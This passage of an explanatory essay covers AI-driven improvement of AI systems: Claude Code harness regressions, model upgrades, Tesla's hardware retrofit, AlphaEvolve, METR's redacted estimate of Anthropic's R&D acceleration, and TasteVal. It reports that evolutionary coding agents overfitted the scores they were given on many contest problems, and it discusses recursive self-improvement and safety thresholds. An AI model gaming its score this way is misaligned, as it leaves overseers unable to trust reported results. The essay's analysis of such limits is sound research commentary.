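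Anthropic's usual tests missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected the rise with that day's load-balancing change. The company now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

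### Three changes to Claude Code's harness

In the spring of 2026, users again complained about Claude Code, and this time the causes were in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems to three changes made between March 4 and April 16. Anthropic found no fault in the API, through which other developers use the models in their own software. Those developers had the same model without the changed harness, which helps to separate the harness's effects from the model's.

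| Change | In effect | Purpose | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour without activity | March 26 to April 10 | Cheaper resumption of a session | A bug deleted it again at every later turn |
| Instruction to write briefly | April 16 to April 20 | Fewer words from a talkative new model | Worse coding |

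All three changes were meant to make the service faster, cheaper or less wordy, but they also reduced the quality of the work. Anthropic deliberately traded some quality for speed when it lowered the default effort. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits for most tasks. Users could switch back to high effort, but most kept the default, and the company reversed the decision after users said they preferred better answers.

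The deletion bug had no such offsetting benefit. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the agent kept losing its earlier reasoning and acted with less and less record of why it was doing what it did. It became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions probably also made the service more expensive, because the harness could no longer reuse text the servers had already processed. Anthropic thinks this explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

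The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the company's own daily use. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Diagnosis was harder still because the lower default effort and the deletion bug were both degrading some users' sessions from March 26 to April 7, so restoring the old default could solve only part of the problem.

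The instruction to write briefly limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regressions in several weeks of internal testing. It ran broader evaluations only after complaints, removing one line of the instructions at a time. One of these evaluations showed a 3 percent drop. The company now plans to test every change to these instructions separately for each model and to introduce riskier changes gradually.

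Anthropic doesn't report how much the other two changes lowered answer quality, so the size of the overall decline is unknown. Fortune (2026) describes users who canceled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". These reactions show that the decline mattered to some customers, but the number of complaints also depends on how many people are watching for a problem.

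### Replacing a chatbot's model

Anthropic added the instruction to write briefly during several weeks of adjusting Claude Code for the release of Claude Opus 4.7, which produced longer answers than Opus 4.6. The instruction made both models worse on the evaluation that detected the problem, so users who stayed with Opus 4.6 got a regression from a change made for Opus 4.7.

With a hosted model, the provider may also decide when the upgrade happens. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent, while the older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version had begun to put formatting marks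 around the code. A person could ignore the marks, but an application that ran the reply directly as code would stop working.

Such a failure is little evidence of how well the new model programs, because the application's developer had relied on a behavior of the old model that was never part of the agreed interface. A frozen version of the model gives developers time to find such dependencies, but only until the provider retires it. More recent updates can still seriously damage an application that nobody adjusts. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini made almost half of the previously correct relevance grades wrong.

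People may also prefer an old model for reasons that accuracy tests don't measure. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, often because they missed GPT-4o's conversational manner, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Nobody measured how much worse off these users were, and people who were content with GPT-5 had less reason to write about it. Still, the reversal shows that a provider can find it necessary to keep an old component after installing one it considers better.

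### Tesla's promise of a new computer

Restoring an old model or instruction takes a provider hours or days. Tesla's driver-assistance system is a much slower test of modular upgrades because its processors are in cars that customers own.

In October 2016, Tesla announced that all its new cars would have the hardware for full autonomy. *Tesla Probably Won't Offer Autonomy Upgrades for Existing Vehicles* (Morris, 2016) reports that owners of older cars were unlikely to get an upgrade, because chief executive Elon Musk wrote that a retrofit would cost more than a new car. Some cars that Tesla sold after the announcement still needed a better computer, and the company later installed one, called Hardware 3, free of charge for owners who had bought its "Full Self-Driving" package. Teslarati describes a Model 3 whose upgrade took days because the first replacement kit didn't work properly.

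Tesla put Hardware 3 in new cars from 2019 and promised that they had "all the hardware needed for full self-driving". Customers paid up to $15,000 for the Full Self-Driving (FSD) package, according to Electrek (2026). Newer software then needed a more capable computer. Cars with Hardware 3 stayed on FSD version 12.6 from early 2025, according to ArenaEV's *Tesla delivers FSD v14 Lite to legacy H3 EVs*, while cars with its successor, Hardware 4 (also called AI4), moved on to later versions.

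Musk promised on a 2024 investor call that Tesla would replace the computers of FSD buyers if Hardware 3 proved inadequate. Notebookcheck reports that he repeated the promise on the next quarterly call and by then thought a replacement would probably be necessary. In April 2026, he said that Hardware 3 cars "simply do not have the capability" to drive without supervision. Tesla offered FSD buyers a retrofit or a discount on a new car. Axios' *Teslas are aging like old smartphones you can't upgrade* (2026) reports that the retrofit now required new cameras and wiring as well as a new computer, for an estimated 3.5 million cars, or 40 percent of all Teslas on the road. Tesla did not give a price or date for the retrofit.

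The main shortage is memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can read from its memory each second. Tesla's published figures were 68 gigabytes per second for a Hardware 3 chip and 224 for AI4, which gives Hardware 3 about a third of AI4's bandwidth. At the shareholders' meeting on December 3, 2026, Musk said that Hardware 3 achieved only about an eighth, and blamed a fault in a part of the chip designed by another company. IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026) calculates that this would be about 28 gigabytes per second, roughly 40 percent of the published figure.

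Memory bandwidth can limit how fast a neural network runs, no matter how fast the chip does arithmetic. Suppose a network has one gigabyte of weights and the processor has to read all of them from memory for each new set of camera images. At 28 gigabytes per second, it can process at most 28 sets per second, compared with 224 at AI4's published bandwidth. Tesla's engineers can make the network smaller or run it less often, but either change may make the car drive worse. In June 2026, the company began giving Hardware 3 cars FSD v14 Lite, a reduced version of the newer software that still requires a driver to supervise.

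The retrofit has since become less likely. On the July investors' call, Musk gave no timetable and pointed to computers still in development instead of AI4 (Haberler, *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor*, 2026). In October, Tesla skipped a question about the upgrade that was among shareholders' five most popular (Lambert, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, 2026). At the December meeting, Musk raised the possibility of a discount on a new car or a transfer of the FSD package to it. *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) concludes that Tesla has in practice dropped the retrofit it announced in April, although the company has published no final terms.

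Tesla could replace the whole computer in its old cars, but the new software had also come to depend on better cameras, and the old cars had the wrong wiring for them. Replacing all three components in several million cars may cost more than the owners paid for the upgrade. If Tesla sells each owner a new car instead, the software remains modular from Tesla's point of view, but the customer has to replace the entire system.

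### More capacity and better answers

Data centers avoid most of these difficulties because an operator can install new chips beside the old ones and move the work over gradually. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. The estimate covers all chips sold to date. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

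This figure measures how much work the chips could do, not how good the agents were. An operator could use the extra capacity to serve 4.6 times as many users with the same model, answer faster or charge less. These changes could improve the service without improving the answers.

Extra capacity can also improve answers, but how much depends on the task. If an agent has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, four independent attempts give it a 76 percent chance of solving it at least once. The user benefits if a test can pick out the correct attempt. Extra attempts don't help if the agent would fail every time because it lacks some piece of knowledge.

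Extra speed reliably makes chess engines stronger because they can search further before each move. Reasoning effort is a similar setting in language models, and Anthropic lowered its default in March 2026, giving up some quality for shorter waits. With more capacity, a provider can set the effort higher or run a larger model. It could instead use the new chips to serve more customers, and which it chooses is a business decision that can't be inferred from an estimate of total capacity.

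## AI developers using AI to improve each layer

A loop that rewrites an agent's harness can't change the model's weights or the chips. Only a developer with data centers can upgrade those, and the leading developers now use their own models to help do it. A model that speeds up the training of its successor comes closer to the self-enhancement described in the classic texts than a benchmark agent that edits itself. But employees still decide what to improve and whether to install the result, so the "self" that improves is the whole company, including its staff, models and chips, rather than any single AI system.

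### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by trial and error. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version one or more scores. The system then repeatedly picks earlier versions from a database, shows them and their scores to a Gemini model, runs the edited program that the model proposes, and stores the result with its score. Google has used it on several layers of its own computing system.

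| Layer | What AlphaEvolve changed | Result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Rule for assigning jobs to machines | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered | Simulation on unseen workloads, then measurement in use |
| Training software | Rule for dividing up matrix multiplications | Kernel 23% faster, Gemini's training time down 1% | Held-out matrix sizes |
| Software for running models | Compiler-generated code for one model on GPUs | Attention kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Human experts |
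| Chips | Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | Unnecessary bits removed | TPU designers |

The scheduling rule shows what such an upgrade looks like. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if its processors are half idle. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a new job would take, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule gives the machine the score

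score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler prefers machines with higher scores. The last two terms penalize an unbalanced fit. A machine where the job would take 20 percent of both resources scores −2.4. One where it would take 10 percent of the processor capacity and 40 percent of the memory scores −4.75, because the job would use up memory and leave processors stranded.

The rule only ranks machines that the scheduler has already confirmed can run the job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that can't run it. This makes the component unusually safe to replace. Google also tried a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but AlphaEvolve's rule worked better and engineers could read it.

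AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a low-level program for a single operation, that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel divides the matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip's memory and on the surrounding operations. AlphaEvolve's new rule for choosing the tile size made the kernel 23 percent faster on average but cut total training time by only 1 percent. If 23 percent faster means 1.23 times as fast, the kernel's running time fell by 19 percent, so by Amdahl's law the kernel had taken up about 5 percent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved.

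The time saved in making this upgrade may matter more than the upgrade's size. Engineers had needed several months to optimize such a kernel, while AlphaEvolve took days. Each new generation of chips needs newly tuned kernels, so this saving can recur.

Software that chip designers use at a later stage independently found the same circuit simplification, so AlphaEvolve only found it earlier. Google DeepMind's later update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that TPU designers now use the system regularly. In it, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next generation of chips, but Google DeepMind doesn't say how much power, area or time the circuit saves. Google DeepMind also credits AlphaEvolve with better rules for what to keep in a cache, found in two days instead of months, and with a 20 percent cut in the extra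 data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. It doesn't say whether any of these changes improved later Gemini models.

The loop is complete only if a better Gemini also makes AlphaEvolve better. Some evidence suggests that it does. AlphaEvolve found worse matrix multiplication methods when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a single small model. However, they call the gains so far "moderate" and write that the feedback takes months. The delay also varies by layer. A faster kernel helps the next training run, while a better circuit helps only after Google finishes designing the chip, has it manufactured and installs it, which can take years.

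### What people still do

According to the paper, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". Defining the "what" can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions.

A search of this kind optimizes whatever score it is given, so the score must be designed carefully. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 121 runs of four similar systems, not including AlphaEvolve itself. The systems most often adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines they added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. When the researchers rescored solutions to programming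 contest problems on private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems. The checks that Google's engineers designed, which use held-out workloads and matrix sizes, are therefore essential to its upgrades.

At Anthropic, the division of labor is similar but covers much more of the work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of the code, and the engineer directs and reviews its work. Anthropic adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity over quality. The figure also doesn't show whether the extra code led to better models sooner.

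### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much the company's AI research and development had accelerated. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

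METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score had been rising fairly steadily, but METR estimates that since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Taking other kinds of evidence into account, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

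The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because Anthropic's earlier models scored too low on the index, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The result also depends on internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. The internal models are hard to fit into that account.

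METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain AI companies' faster pace, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that share refers to the extra progress, a company now moving at 2.0 times its old pace would move at about 1.2 times that pace without AI's help.

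METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. One possible cause is human effort. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributed the jump in Mythos Preview to human efforts but gave no details. Another possible cause is a better training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress across the industry on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. METR's comparison period begins before the first reasoning models, so part of the measured acceleration may come from the switch to them.

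### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and say which findings depended on the missing evidence. It quotes Anthropic's explanation that the confidential details could help Anthropic's competitors move faster.

The technology writer Ramez Naam objects that this leaves the conclusion too hard to verify. His objection is strongest against the 80 percent figure. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are among the redacted parts. Cotra works at METR but did not work on METR's report or see the full version. Outsiders know the range of estimates from the AECI, but they can't examine the argument about causes. METR writes that much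 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's reason for secrecy is credible, because a detailed account of what speeds up its research would help its competitors. But an earlier case shows how much a public version can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

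The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. In Cotra's summary, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

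METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgment where nobody else can check it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's previous risk report and found the evidence inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. Having a second group with the same access would still be better than trusting METR alone.

### How well models choose experiments

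Writing code is only part of research. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well models do this. Their benchmark has eight tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out on a single GPU for up to 40 hours. The researchers gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and the same budget, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They then calculated

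compute multiplier = GPU time the expert needed / GPU time the model needed

for the same score. A multiplier of 2 has the same effect as a GPU that runs experiments twice as fast.

Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a wide 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

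The models' final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no clear acceleration, though recent models reach an expert's result much sooner.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for new ideas, and found no structural component that wasn't already in the literature. They found none in the experts' submissions either, about 72 percent of which combined known methods without changing them. The lack of new ideas may therefore reflect the short tasks as much as the models' limits.

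Two weaknesses could keep models from running a series of upgrades unaided. In the best human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it risks adopting changes that only seem to help because of noise, as self-editing agents have done. Models also did worse without a clear score to aim at. On four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 when the researchers withheld the scoring method, though four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop.

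### Separate parts or whole new models

AlphaEvolve's upgrades at Google are strictly modular. Each one replaced a single rule, kernel or circuit with another that did the same job, and left the rest of the system unchanged. Where Google reports the effect on a whole system, the upgrade saved about 1 percent of time or capacity. A Gemini model trained 1 percent faster isn't more capable unless Google uses the saved time to train it further.

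METR's doubling, by contrast, concerns whole new models. A new Claude model can differ from the last one in its weights, training data, methods and training computation all at once, and the AECI can't separate their effects. TasteVal is an intermediate case because its experiments change parts of a training recipe, but the effect of a change appears only after training. Anthropic's count of merged code covers all kinds of software and isn't broken down by layer.

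The evidence for fast, AI-assisted progress mostly supports Chalmers's version of the claim, in which an extendible method produces each successor as a whole system. It offers little indication of whether a system could get as far by replacing its parts one at a time. Modular upgrades still contribute, because each training run uses the latest kernels, chips and data tools, but nobody has published a figure for how much of the progress they account for together.

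### Whether the loop will keep accelerating

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress implies a far larger effect on researchers. If extra training computation and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four units without faster growth in computation requires three units from better methods. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.

Methods also depend on two inputs, researchers' work and computation for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

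progress in methods ∝ √(research work × experimental computation)

so raising progress by a factor of 2 to 3 through research work alone requires 4 to 9 times as much of it. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10, because the easiest discoveries come first and faster research uses them up sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speedup at about 12.

If discoveries keep getting harder, AI's help has to grow just to keep progress at twice its old pace, and has to grow faster still for progress to accelerate further. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But METR measured only one change of pace, and one change can't show whether the next will be larger or smaller.

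Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the change is due to AI. Researchers who work faster need more computation to test their ideas, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to supply it. This is different from the computation for training finished models, which METR ruled out as the explanation. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research work)^0.55 × (experimental computation)^0.45

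and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50 percent. A made-up case shows why the share is so sensitive. If software progress became 2.5 times as fast with no extra computation for experiments, research work would have had to increase 5.3-fold. If that computation had also tripled beyond its earlier trend, a 2.2-fold increase in research work would have been enough.

If Tadepalli is right, the loop depends on the supply of chips. A company can shift chips from other uses to its researchers, but only until there are none left to shift. After that, growth depends on factories, power and data centers, which AI has so far sped up much less than it has software. Epoch AI already expects capacity to run agents to grow more slowly.

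Choosing experiments better lets a company learn more from the chips it has. If TasteVal's trend held for full-scale research, the gain would be equivalent to doubling the speed of those chips every three months. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that their tasks are small, quick to score and run on one GPU. When they put their estimate into an existing forecasting model, the probability rose from 51 to 88 percent that better research judgment alone would lead to runaway progress, but they call such results naive extrapolations. Models can also need fewer experiments if they think longer between them. Longer thinking raised Opus 5.0's efficiency by a factor of 1.38 and cost 53 percent more, but the uncertainty range includes no gain.

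Testing is another limit, and it tightens as a system improves. The number of trials needed to detect a gain is inversely proportional to the square of the gain's size, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many trials. This is why Stockfish's developers need so many games to confirm a small improvement. For training methods, each trial may be a training run, and small runs can miss methods that help only at large scale. Outside evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

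METR looked for such limits inside Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Its analysis of these limits is also redacted, so readers can't tell whether it considered the supply of chips for experiments as Tadepalli does. The finding is some evidence about 2027 but hardly any about later years.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between the two sides. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

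The evidence that AI can improve AI systems comes almost entirely from tasks whose results can be checked. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic score, TasteVal's tasks come with one, and METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Much AI research is of this kind, including making kernels faster and lowering training loss, so AI could improve AI systems a great deal without taking on work that is harder to check. Deciding which abilities the next model should have, and whether it is safe to release, is more open-ended. If such decisions take up a fifth of the time between models, and people keep making them at the same speed, automating everything else can make the cycle at most five times as fast.
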